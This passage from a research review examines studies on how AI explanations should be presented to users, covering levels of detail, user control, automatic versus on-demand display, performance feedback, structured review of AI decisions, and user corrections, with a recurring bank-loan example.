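Doctors had more specific wishes. *Explainable recommendation* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2021) describes two online design sessions in which eight doctors sketched how an AI tool should explain its advice on whether to approve a prescription. The doctors wanted to put the reasons in their own order and to set how similar a past patient had to be to count as an example. Six grouped related items, such as everything about a patient's smoking. Two wanted to see only features with at least a 15% influence on the AI's reasoning.

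Shortening a list this way can hide a lot. In the full list of features for the refused loan, the points for and against the applicant total 32, ignoring their signs. Only the debt payments (12 points) and the late payments (7) pass a 15% threshold. The other five items, which together make up 41% of the total, disappear. One of them is the applicant's income, which a loan officer may need to check.

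Naiseh and colleagues warn that letting users freely choose what an explanation includes could bias their trust. One clinician in their study wanted to exclude the patient's age from future explanations. If the model gave age too much weight, this clinician would be less likely to find out.

The researchers asked the doctors in the design sessions to think of any extra features they would like, which encouraged long wish lists. In an earlier part of the study, 16 other clinicians used a mock-up of the tool, and some skipped its explanations because they seemed long, repetitive or a distraction from the decision. Users like these are unlikely to spend time customizing explanations.

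Others mainly want explanations to be available when they need them. In *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents*, Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues (2025) showed six Belgian pupils a prototype that recommended school exercises. Two said they wouldn't always look at the explanations but wanted them on demand, for example when they were making many mistakes.

### A recommender with three levels of detail

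Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Explanation with Varying Level of Details*, built a program that gives users this kind of choice. It works out researchers' interests from their publications and recommends papers to read. Each level of explanation adds to the one before:

| Level | What it shows | How the user gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The user's five main interests, and how well each paper matches them | Automatically |
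| Basic | Which papers the program would still recommend if the user's interests changed | "What-if?" button |
| Intermediate | The paper's keywords, and how similar each one is to each interest | "Why?" button |
| Advanced | A flowchart of how the program calculates the match, using the user's own data | "How?" button |

Fourteen students and researchers aged 20 to 39 tried all three levels. In interviews, they said which level was best for different purposes:

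| Purpose | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a paper is relevant | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Making the program transparent | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Trusting the program | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The best level of detail depended on the purpose as well as the person. The flowchart made the program seem most transparent, but more people found the intermediate level best for choosing papers. Most people expected to open the flowchart at least once but not often. Computer scientists tended to skip its details because they felt they already knew how the algorithm worked, so automatically giving experts the most detail would not have suited them. Some people without this background wanted more help with the technical terms.

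All 14 participants wanted to keep the ability to choose, but the study had no version without this choice, so it can't show that choosing helped them. Participants had also watched a video about the explanations, and the researchers had asked them to look at every level, so we don't know how many would have pressed "How?" on their own.

Some participants also valued control because changing the interests that the program used gave them better recommendations. This is control over what the system does, like the right to refuse a car's lane change, and people may want it even if they have little interest in explanations.

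### Control without extra information

Control is hard to test separately from information. Suppose one group reads a single counterfactual about a refused loan, while another moves sliders and sees 50 counterfactuals. If the second group understands the model better, the reason may be the extra examples rather than the sliders.

Many earlier comparisons of static and interactive explanations had this problem, according to Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*. Their results also conflicted. Cheng and colleagues (2019) found that sliders improved people's understanding but took more time, whereas Bove and colleagues (2022) found that an interactive display made people more satisfied without improving their understanding.

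Kölmel and colleagues asked 64 students of technical subjects in Karlsruhe, Germany, with an average age of 23, to work out within 30 minutes how a model sorted records into two classes. All the students could generate as many counterfactuals as they liked, and the researchers varied only who controlled the settings.

Each record contained five numbers, labelled A to E. Only A, B and C affected the class. Participants couldn't tell this from the labels, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew about, say, income and debt. They chose one of ten records and pressed a button, and the program displayed ten altered versions that the model would put in the other class.

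The program looked for versions as close as possible to the original record, using this measure:

distance = sum over all features of (weight × size of the change ÷ range of the feature)

Suppose that raising A by 20 or raising B by 5 would each change the class. A ranges from 0 to 100 and B from 0 to 20. With both weights at 1, the distances are 20/100 = 0.20 for A and 5/20 = 0.25 for B, so the program selects the change to A. Doubling A's weight raises its distance to 0.40, and the program then selects the change to B. Users set each feature's weight with a slider, which they could also use to exclude the feature so that the program would not change it.

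One group's sliders stayed in the neutral position. For the second group, the program chose random settings each time and showed them on locked sliders. The third group moved the sliders themselves.

| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Said they understood the algorithm (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
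| Satisfaction with the explanations (1–7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

Tested understanding and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected random settings to work best because they offer variety without the effort of choosing. Participants who controlled the settings were significantly more frustrated than both other groups. They also found the task more mentally demanding than the group with fixed settings did, and felt they understood the algorithm less well.

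Kölmel and colleagues suggest that participants with fixed settings overestimated their understanding, as people often do with complex things. But the question was whether they understood how "the application's algorithm" worked. Participants with sliders may have taken this to include the sliders, which would have given them more to understand.

All three groups had equal access to counterfactuals, but the group with fixed settings used it less. Judging by the published averages, participants with fixed settings generated roughly 30 sets each, while those in the other two groups generated more than 70 each. The fixed group's sets also varied less, because its settings never forced the program to leave a feature unchanged. The fairest test of control is therefore to compare random settings with the user's own, and that comparison shows no benefit for understanding. The fixed group also did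 as well on the test as the others, even though its participants saw fewer examples.

With only 21 or 22 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of user control, compared with fixed settings, from 1.2 points worse to 0.6 points better on the ten-point test. The model was also simple, and every group averaged above 7. Control might be more useful with a model that has 50 features, where people need to concentrate on a few at a time. The participants also didn't use the model to make decisions, so the study can't show whether control helps people catch the model's errors.

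These sliders changed which counterfactuals the program looked for, while the people in interviews mostly wanted to choose whether to see an explanation and how long it should be. Pressing "Why?" takes one click, but a slider mainly helps someone who already has a theory about the model to test. The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of which direction on the slider made a feature more likely to change. If the instructions were equally unclear, they may have caused some of the frustration. The result is good evidence against assuming that more control brings more understanding, but it provides little evidence about whether a simple button for more detail would help.

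### Explanations that people don't open

People may not press a simple explanation button, or may not find what they need when they do. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied this with 43 people who had no technical knowledge of AI, 31 working in eight groups and 12 working alone. The participants considered an algorithm developed for Austria's public employment agency to predict a job-seeker's chance of finding work.

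The researchers wrote 36 explanation cards at three levels of detail. Participants received the basic cards and an overview of all the questions, and could request the other cards at any time. One of their four tasks was to say whether a fictional job-seeker's chance was high, medium or low. The basic cards showed roughly how much each feature counted, and a deeper level gave the exact weights needed to calculate his score.

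None of the groups calculated the exact score. A member of one group said, "I need an exact value for the weighting", but the group settled for an estimate. The simplified card was meant to make the algorithm easier to understand, but here it made the exact figures harder to work out.

People working alone often did calculate the score. Counting from the published results, they completed about 3.2 of the four tasks correctly, compared with 2.2 for people in groups. They also had 20 minutes instead of 15, so the difference isn't due only to working alone. So some novices can use layered detail well if they have time and a definite question to answer, though people often lack both in everyday use.

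Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' cognitive abilities*, tested what happens when a tutoring program automatically opens the explanations of its hints. The program teaches university students to solve problems in which every choice must satisfy a set of rules, and it can explain in up to six pages why it chose each hint.

Conati and colleagues (2021) had found that students with a low need for cognition paid less attention to these explanations. They also found that students low in conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and pursue goals, learned more with the explanations than without them, while highly conscientious students learned less with them. Bahel and colleagues therefore recruited only students who scored low on both traits, since these students seemed likely to benefit from the explanations but unlikely to open them.

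Sixteen students could open the explanations on demand. For another 20, the first page opened automatically beside each hint. If they tried to close it within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading.

| Result | On demand | Opened automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the first page | 7 of 16 | All 20 |
| Opened further pages | 3 of 16 | 14 of 20 |
| Time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 s | 34.1 s |
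| Learning gain | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The learning gain is a student's improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. For example, a student who goes from 10 to 17 marks on a 20-mark test has a gain of 0.7.

Of the nine students described earlier who never opened an explanation, three hadn't noticed the button. When the first page opened automatically, students looked at it for about as long (12 seconds per hint) as those who had chosen to open it (13 seconds). Their low need for cognition apparently discouraged them from opening the explanation more than from reading it. The automatic opening accounts for most of the effect, since seven of the ten students who saw the message asking them to stay dismissed it.

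The difference in learning is surprisingly large. The explanations told students why the program had chosen a hint, not how to solve the problem, so they could help only indirectly, perhaps by persuading students to take the hints seriously. Students who spent more time on the explanations generally learned more, but two of the three on-demand students who went beyond the first page spent a very long time on the explanations and learned very little. The study needs repeating with more students before anyone relies on the size of this difference.

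Students didn't like the automatic explanations any better, and tended to rate them as more distracting and confusing than the on-demand group rated theirs, although the differences weren't significant. The on-demand ratings came only from students who had chosen to open an explanation, so they are probably too favorable. Students also spent less time on the automatic page as they received more hints, from between 5 and 40 seconds for the first few to 5 seconds or less for later ones.

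### Does need for cognition predict who benefits?

The tutoring experiment can't show that explanations should depend on personality, because it included no students who scored high on the two traits. Opening the first page automatically might help everyone.

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared people with a high and a low need for cognition. The 288 online participants each decided whether to approve eight loans. Some had no AI advice, some had advice without an explanation, and the rest had advice with one of four kinds of explanation, which was always visible. The AI was right about five of the eight loans.

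When people had explanations, the half of the sample with a high need for cognition and the half with a low need did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the decisions. The published figures make a large difference in accuracy unlikely. If the low-need half were right 50% of the time, the high-need half would be right between about 46% and 56% of the time. Both halves ranked the explanation as more important to their decisions than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

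The two experiments fit together if need for cognition has more effect on whether people seek an explanation than on what they do with one already on the screen. Cau and Spano describe two studies of music recommendations that support this idea. Explanations that users had to open made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need less confident. When the explanations were always visible, need for cognition did not affect how people perceived them.

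Other results don't fit this pattern. In another experiment by Cau and Spano, on job applications, need for cognition made no difference even though explanations were available on demand. In a study of nutrition advice by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), people with a high need for cognition learned more from explanations, although nobody had to request them. A short personality test is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much explanation each person gets.

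### Who should decide what appears

A designer can let the user choose the explanation, have the system adapt it to the user, or set a default that the user can change. None of these studies compared all three policies, so the evidence for each comes from different experiments.

Letting users choose is the approach best supported by what people say they want. It also suits people with a specific question, like those who worked alone and found the employment algorithm's exact weights. But it did not improve understanding in the Karlsruhe experiment, and more than half of the students in the tutoring experiment's on-demand group never opened an explanation. People may also need little control to be satisfied. Kölmel and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) in which people wanted some control over an algorithm but did not particularly care about having more.

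Some evidence supports having the system adapt its explanations to users, mostly from small changes for well-defined groups. Bahel and colleagues describe a program for learning probability that told students who wanted to learn that a suggestion would help them learn, and told those who wanted to finish quickly that it would save them time. These personalised explanations improved learning. In another study they describe, patients and clinicians each preferred the version designed for them, but this is evidence only of what they preferred.

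Systems can also adapt explanations to the case instead of the person. One doctor in the design sessions wanted to see similar past patients first if the patient had a virus linked to the cancer type. This doesn't require predicting anyone's personality, but Naiseh and colleagues did not test whether it would improve decisions.

A default that users can change seems the best choice for most systems, although the evidence is indirect. People did as well on tests of understanding with fixed settings as with settings they chose themselves, and the fixed settings caused less mental demand and frustration. The tutoring experiment also supports a default at least as much as it supports personalisation, because every student in the automatic group got the same first page and could close it or read further, and the researchers, not the program, had identified the students' traits. Kölmel and colleagues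 also recommend sensible defaults, with more controls appearing gradually, each with a short note on what it can reveal about the model.

The main argument against one default for everyone is the earlier finding that highly conscientious students learned less with explanations, so the default has to be easy to turn off. Bahel and colleagues also suggest that the program could detect falling attention and switch to on-demand explanations when a student starts ignoring the automatic ones. But a student may be ignoring them because they are too hard to follow, and after the switch would miss the help that a simpler version could have given.

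Many users will never change the default, so it has to include whatever the task requires. A person who must calculate a score needs the exact weights on the first screen, or at least a clear link to them. Users who change the default should be able to see what they are leaving out. A bank could let its loan officers hide minor features but keep a line at the bottom of the list summarizing what is hidden. With the 15% threshold, that line would read "5 more items, 41% of the total influence."

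## Whether feedback on performance helps people use explanations

A good default can show users the right explanation, but they still have to learn when it should change their mind. One way to teach them is performance feedback, which tells them afterwards whether they or the AI were right. It differs from a progress report, which describes unfinished work.

Experiments on feedback test whether explanations make feedback more instructive, whether feedback helps people use AI advice and its explanations, and whether letting users send feedback to the system helps. A positive result on one of these questions is not evidence about the other two.

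### Feedback with an explanation attached

Förster and colleagues studied the first question with 573 online participants, who matched ten Google Street View pictures to Berlin, Hamburg, Tel Aviv or Jerusalem. After each answer, participants pressed a button to see which city the AI would have chosen. For 281 participants, the program also highlighted the parts of the picture that most influenced the AI's choice, such as the red brick buildings typical of Hamburg. The other 292 saw only the AI's answer.

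The researchers counted each person's correct matches and asked how informative the feedback was and how much they had learned. They also split participants by prior knowledge, which here meant having visited Germany or Israel at least once. The table gives the effect of adding explanations, in standard deviations:

| Effect on | No visit (233 people) | At least one visit (340 people) |
|---|---|---|
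| How informative the feedback seemed | +0.29 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Correct matches, direct effect | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.18 (p < 0.1) |
| Correct matches, through more informative feedback | +0.07 (p < 0.1) | Not significant |
| Self-rated learning, through more informative feedback | +0.20 | Not significant |

People who had visited neither country found the feedback more informative with explanations, and those who found it more informative felt they had learned more. Only the explanations were assigned at random, so feeling that they were learning may also have led people to call the feedback informative.

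The effects on actual performance were small. Participants matched 5.3 pictures correctly on average, and the published correlation implies that explanations added about a quarter of a picture, which could be due to chance. The evidence about prior knowledge is also weaker than it looks, because a rough calculation suggests that even the gap between 0.29 and 0.03 could be due to chance.

Participants' sense of learning was almost uncorrelated with how well they did (0.06). People who had visited one of the countries did slightly better with explanations but didn't feel they had learned more. In focus groups, AI experts and students suggested that knowledgeable people learn without noticing it. The visitors' small improvement may also have been due to chance.

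The experiment took about eight minutes and had no later test without the AI, so it can't show whether any learning lasted. Participants never found out the true city, and the AI was right about only 88% of pictures in testing. If the AI mistook a Berlin street for one in Hamburg, participants would learn a false rule from the highlighted bricks and have a reason to believe it. Förster and colleagues did not separate the effects of correct and incorrect feedback.

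### Correcting people's opinion of their own skill

People may ignore good advice because they overestimate themselves. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who are poor at a task to think they are better at it than they are. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether performance feedback could correct this overestimation and improve people's use of AI advice. The experiment varied feedback and explanations separately, so it could also show whether the two work better together.

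The 249 participants answered multiple-choice questions about the logic of short passages. In one, a physician argues that a country has fewer ulcers because doctors there prescribe less ulcer medicine, and participants had to pick the fact that would most strengthen the argument. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer.

Participants answered six questions, then four, then another six. For half of them, the middle four were a tutorial. After each of these questions, they saw the correct answer, and if they had chosen a different one, they also read why the correct answer was right and theirs was wrong. The other half answered the same four questions without feedback. Half of each group also saw explanations that highlighted the five pieces of text that had most influenced the AI's advice. After each set of six, participants estimated how many they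 had got right.

In the first set, people who overestimated their score adopted the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who estimated correctly. He et al. conclude that overconfidence makes people rely too little on AI. Part of the difference could also arise because relying too little on the AI made people more likely to overestimate their score. The AI was right on four of the six questions, so people who ignored it tended to score lower, and a low score makes an estimate more likely to be too high.

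The tutorial seemed to have opposite effects on people who had underestimated and overestimated themselves:

| Average before → after the tutorial | Underestimated themselves (37 people) | Overestimated themselves (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
| Adopted the AI's correct answer after a wrong one of their own | 68% → 45% | 24% → 36% |
| Kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong | 72% → 30% | 29% → 52% |

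All three declines in the first group were significant, but the improvements in the second were not after correction for multiple tests. He and colleagues suggest that people who learned they had underestimated themselves came to feel superior to the AI.

But much of this pattern could have appeared without a tutorial. Suppose someone usually gets four of six questions right and always estimates four. If they get lucky and score five in one set, they count as an underestimator. In the next set they will probably score about four again, with or without a tutorial. Someone who was unlucky in the first set would seem to improve for the same reason. Both groups' scores moved towards the experiment's overall average of 57%.

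The same problem affects the finding that the tutorial made people's estimates more accurate. The average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so the error was likely to fall even without the tutorial.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. In the final six questions, neither the tutorial, the explanations, nor their combination had a significant effect on performance or reliance. He and colleagues think the tutorial's good and bad effects cancelled each other out. A simpler possibility is that it had little effect on anyone. The researchers planned the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small one.

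Two details of the design may also have limited the benefit of feedback. The AI was wrong on half of the tutorial questions but only a third of the others, so the feedback made it seem less accurate than it was. Only 28% of the people who saw the highlighted text rated it as helpful or very helpful, so it may have contained little that feedback could teach people to use.

### Feedback after every case

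Four questions may be too few to learn from. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 124 participants watched an AI play a simple strategy game and predicted what it would do next. As feedback, they saw what it actually did after each of their 14 predictions. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation: a map of what the AI was paying attention to, bars showing the rewards it expected, or both.

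There was no evidence that any group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, though some decisions were much harder to predict than others, which could have hidden a modest improvement. When participants described how the AI worked at the end, only those who had seen both explanations did significantly better than those who had seen none. Everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't show what feedback added, but it does show that giving people the correct answer after every case doesn't guarantee visible improvement.

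Few experiments seem to vary performance feedback and explanations together, and two recent ones only come close. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested text explanations, visual explanations, the AI's confidence level and "human feedback" as separate conditions. Only the confidence level produced a significant change in reliance from one phase to the next. Since no group in this comparison received both feedback and an explanation, the results don't show how the two work together.

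*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on a language model's predictions more when it also explained them. But much of the increase came from cases in which the prediction was wrong, and people's accuracy hardly changed. Feedback on those cases might have taught them to read the explanations more critically, so it would be worth testing feedback and explanations together.

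### Confirming success and exposing errors

Feedback can confirm a correct decision or point out a mistake, and the two kinds may have different effects. The tutorial by He and colleagues gave both, so its results can't show which kind helped or harmed people.

Feedback can mislead people when it covers only the AI's errors or only its successes. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. A loan officer who hears only about the AI's errors could therefore start rejecting good advice, while one who hears only about its successes has no reason to question bad advice.

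A single score doesn't solve this problem, as the earlier example of an officer who saw persuasive explanations shows. That officer got 80 of 100 decisions right, which looks respectable. Sorting the decisions by whether the AI was right shows what went wrong:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer followed the AI | 76 | 16 |
| Officer overrode the AI | 4 | 4 |

Feedback in the top left and bottom right cells is reinforcing, because it confirms that the officer was right to follow the AI in the first case and to override it in the second. In the other two cells, the officer either followed the AI when it was wrong or overrode it when it was right, and these errors need opposite corrections.

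This kind of feedback could also make explanations more useful by showing the officer which ones to reread. In the explanations for the 16 cases of bad advice, the officer could look for a warning sign they had missed, such as an outdated income figure. None of these experiments tested such a report, so its value is unknown.

### When the right answer comes late or never

Giving feedback on performance requires someone to know the right answer. Researchers can choose questions with known answers, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a customer repays a loan, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

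Suppose an AI recommends approving 60 of 100 applicants and refusing 40, and the loan officer always agrees. Three years later, 54 of the 60 borrowers have repaid, so the AI seems 90% accurate. If 16 of the refused applicants would also have repaid, the AI was right about only 78 of the 100 applicants. The bank can't discover this, because it learns only whether approved applicants repay.

Some problems have no single right answer. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who uses an AI's advice to look after a grandparent from a distance. Several responses to a problem might work, and only the carer knows the grandparent well enough to judge them.

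*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three experiments in which people who knew nothing about a model's performance judged it partly by how often it agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. The more it agreed, the more they relied on it. This effect changed once they received information about the model's overall performance.

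This is a reasonable shortcut if people are usually right when they feel sure. It fails when a person and a model make the same mistake, because their agreement makes both seem more reliable. It can also fail when people feel sure only about the easy cases. An officer and an AI may agree on every applicant with a high income and no debts, but that is weak evidence of how well the AI judges a self-employed applicant with an irregular income.

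Even accurate feedback can mislead people if they see only a few cases. An AI that is right 80% of the time will get ten cases in a row right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A person who handles 100 cases will see, on average, about two runs of ten or more correct answers. If each run makes them check less, they will be least careful when the AI next makes an error.

A simple formula shows how little a short run proves. If an AI has been right n times in a row, the highest error rate that is still plausible is

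1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At this error rate, a run of that length would still happen 5% of the time.

| Correct answers in a row | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

The formula is valid only if the next cases resemble the previous ones. If the bank starts lending to a new group of customers, even 100 correct answers may be a poor guide to accuracy for that group.

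This matters for the people in the car experiment who wanted an assistant to explain less as it proved reliable. After ten successful tasks, they might trust it, even though its true failure rate could still be one in four. A designer could wait for a longer record before reducing the detail, and keep separate records for different kinds of task.

An explanation could show that an AI's answer was correct only by luck. If an AI refuses an applicant who should be refused, but bases the decision on someone else's debts, only the explanation reveals the fault. However, the dropout experiment showed that people seldom study explanations of answers they already agree with, so they need some other reason to look.

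### A routine for reviewing the AI

After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) gives people a reason to use explanations by having them review an AI's decisions in a fixed order. It adapts a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s to learn from training exercises. A facilitator first explains the setting and the AI's goal. For each decision, the reviewer then considers what should happen, what did happen, why it happened and what to learn from it. At the end, the reviewer draws conclusions from all the decisions.

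Khanna and colleagues tested the routine with 65 people who had played strategy games but had never studied AI. The participants watched an AI lose a game and looked for flaws in its reasoning at two points. Everyone saw the same explanation, a tree diagram showing the moves the AI had evaluated, the situations it predicted would follow and its estimated chance of winning.

The 33 people who used the routine predicted the AI's move and then wrote down what it had done, why, and what they would change. They had to finish checking one row of the diagram before moving to the next, and could label the problems they found. The other 32 also predicted the move and described what happened, but searched the diagram however they liked.

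The diagram contained ten known flaws. The researchers had taken them from the AI's real mistakes and exaggerated some to make them noticeable. They measured success in two ways:

recall = known flaws found ÷ all known flaws

precision = reports of known flaws ÷ all reports

The actual scoring also gave partial credit for incomplete descriptions.

| Average result | With the routine | Without it |
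|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

All three differences were significant, and more people found each of the ten flaws with the routine than without it. Khanna and colleagues write that the routine made people almost six times as likely to find a given flaw, but this figure is an odds ratio. Recall, which is easier to interpret, was about three times as high with the routine.

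Even with the routine, participants found the equivalent of only 2.3 out of ten flaws, and more than four-fifths of their reports did not match a known flaw. These averages imply about 11 unmatched reports per person, compared with five to six without the routine. In a bank or hospital, someone would have to investigate each unmatched report.

The routine's great advantage over ordinary performance feedback is that it doesn't require knowing the right answer. In one case, the AI predicted that its opponent would have two fighters of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent had only one building that could produce them, and it could make only one per round. In another, the AI estimated its chance of winning at above 99% with one move and 0.1% with an almost identical one. Without waiting for the result, a person who knows the game can see that these predictions can't be right.

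The experiment can't show which part of the routine helped. The questions may have made people think harder, or the rule about finishing each row may just have made them look at more of the diagram. In earlier studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said the routine helped them organise their thoughts and think logically about the AI, which fits either explanation.

The routine also takes a lot of time. Participants had a 30-to-40-minute tutorial and then spent 10 to 40 minutes on each of the two decisions. A loan officer couldn't do that for every applicant, but a bank could use the routine on a few applications a month, including some where the officer and the AI agreed, since a mistake they shared would otherwise go unnoticed.

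### Letting users correct the system

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments, one with a weaker model and one with a better one, to test how people respond to a model's explanations with and without a way to correct it. With the weaker model, people found explanations frustrating if they couldn't give feedback. The results for the better model suggested that designers shouldn't ask users for detailed corrections without also showing them explanations.

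People also expected the model to improve whether or not they had given it feedback. Explaining a mistake can therefore give people false hope that the system will learn from it. If a bank's model changes only once a year, the bank should tell users so on the screen.

Kim, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload Through Interactive Process*, found benefits from a more direct form of correction. In their study, 24 people used a film recommender that showed how much each film's genre, actors and other features had counted towards the recommendation. Twelve could correct these weights with sliders, while the other 12 could only click "Like" or "Dislike". Participants asked for new recommendations as often as they wanted, about 18 times on average, and rated their experience each time.

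Between the first five rounds and the last five, people with sliders came to rate their own performance higher and the task as less mentally demanding. People without sliders came to find the task more demanding, and their ratings of their own performance did not rise. Both performance and mental demand were self-rated, so the improvement in performance is not a test result.

Kim and colleagues also report that the sliders improved people's understanding, but they measured something closer to agreement. For each of ten explanations, participants said whether it was correct and how confident they were, from 1 to 9. Someone who agreed with all ten at full confidence got the maximum score of 90, even if the explanations were wrong. People with sliders had also shaped the recommender to fit their tastes, so they had more reason to agree with its explanations.

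Both groups could send feedback, so the study doesn't compare feedback with no feedback. Clicking "Dislike" halved all of a film's weights, but participants didn't know this. People with sliders could make a precise correction and see its effect, while the others saw the recommendations change for reasons they couldn't work out, which may be why the task became more tiring for them. The sliders in the Karlsruhe experiment may have had the opposite effect on mental demand because they only changed which examples appeared, while the sliders in this study led to better film recommendations.

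In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) had users set limits on the explanations rather than correct the model. In their game, players tried to choose a healthy diet for an imaginary creature from five plants, only three of which mattered. Players first said how many leaves of each plant they were willing to use. If their diet failed, they could press a help button for a counterfactual explanation, which showed a diet within those limits that would have worked.

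The researchers compared two methods of generating these suggestions, UFCE and DiCE, with a version that had none. UFCE searched for the change closest to what the player had entered, while DiCE searched for changes that were both close and varied. Of the 101 people recruited, 86 finished, and the analysis covers 70: 20 with UFCE, 26 with DiCE and 24 without suggestions.

Players scored highest with UFCE, followed by DiCE and then no suggestions, and all three differences were significant. Both groups that received suggestions were also better at naming the plants that mattered than the group that didn't. Trust in the system did not differ between the three groups. Players rated UFCE significantly better than DiCE on four of 16 survey questions, including how confident they felt in the suggestions.

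These results don't show that giving input helped, because every group that received suggestions also gave input. The higher scores are unsurprising, since the suggestions contained diets that would work. The comparison between the two methods is more informative, but the researchers excluded 10 of the 36 people who had finished with DiCE and three of the 23 who had finished with UFCE, most of them for failing an attention check. With groups this small, the uneven exclusions could have affected the result.

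Setting limits on which changes an explanation can suggest suits a refused loan applicant, who knows better than the bank which changes are realistic. Someone who can't earn more this year but could pay off a credit card needs a counterfactual about debt rather than income. The limits affect only the advice the applicant gets, so a mistake in them does little harm to anyone else.

Correcting the model is riskier than correcting its input data. Users of a film recommender are the best judges of their own taste, so their corrections are unlikely to be wrong. But a loan officer who thinks the model gives too much weight to late payments may be mistaken, and the change would affect every later applicant. The bank could correct a wrong income figure immediately, but use past loans to test any proposed change to the weights before adopting it.
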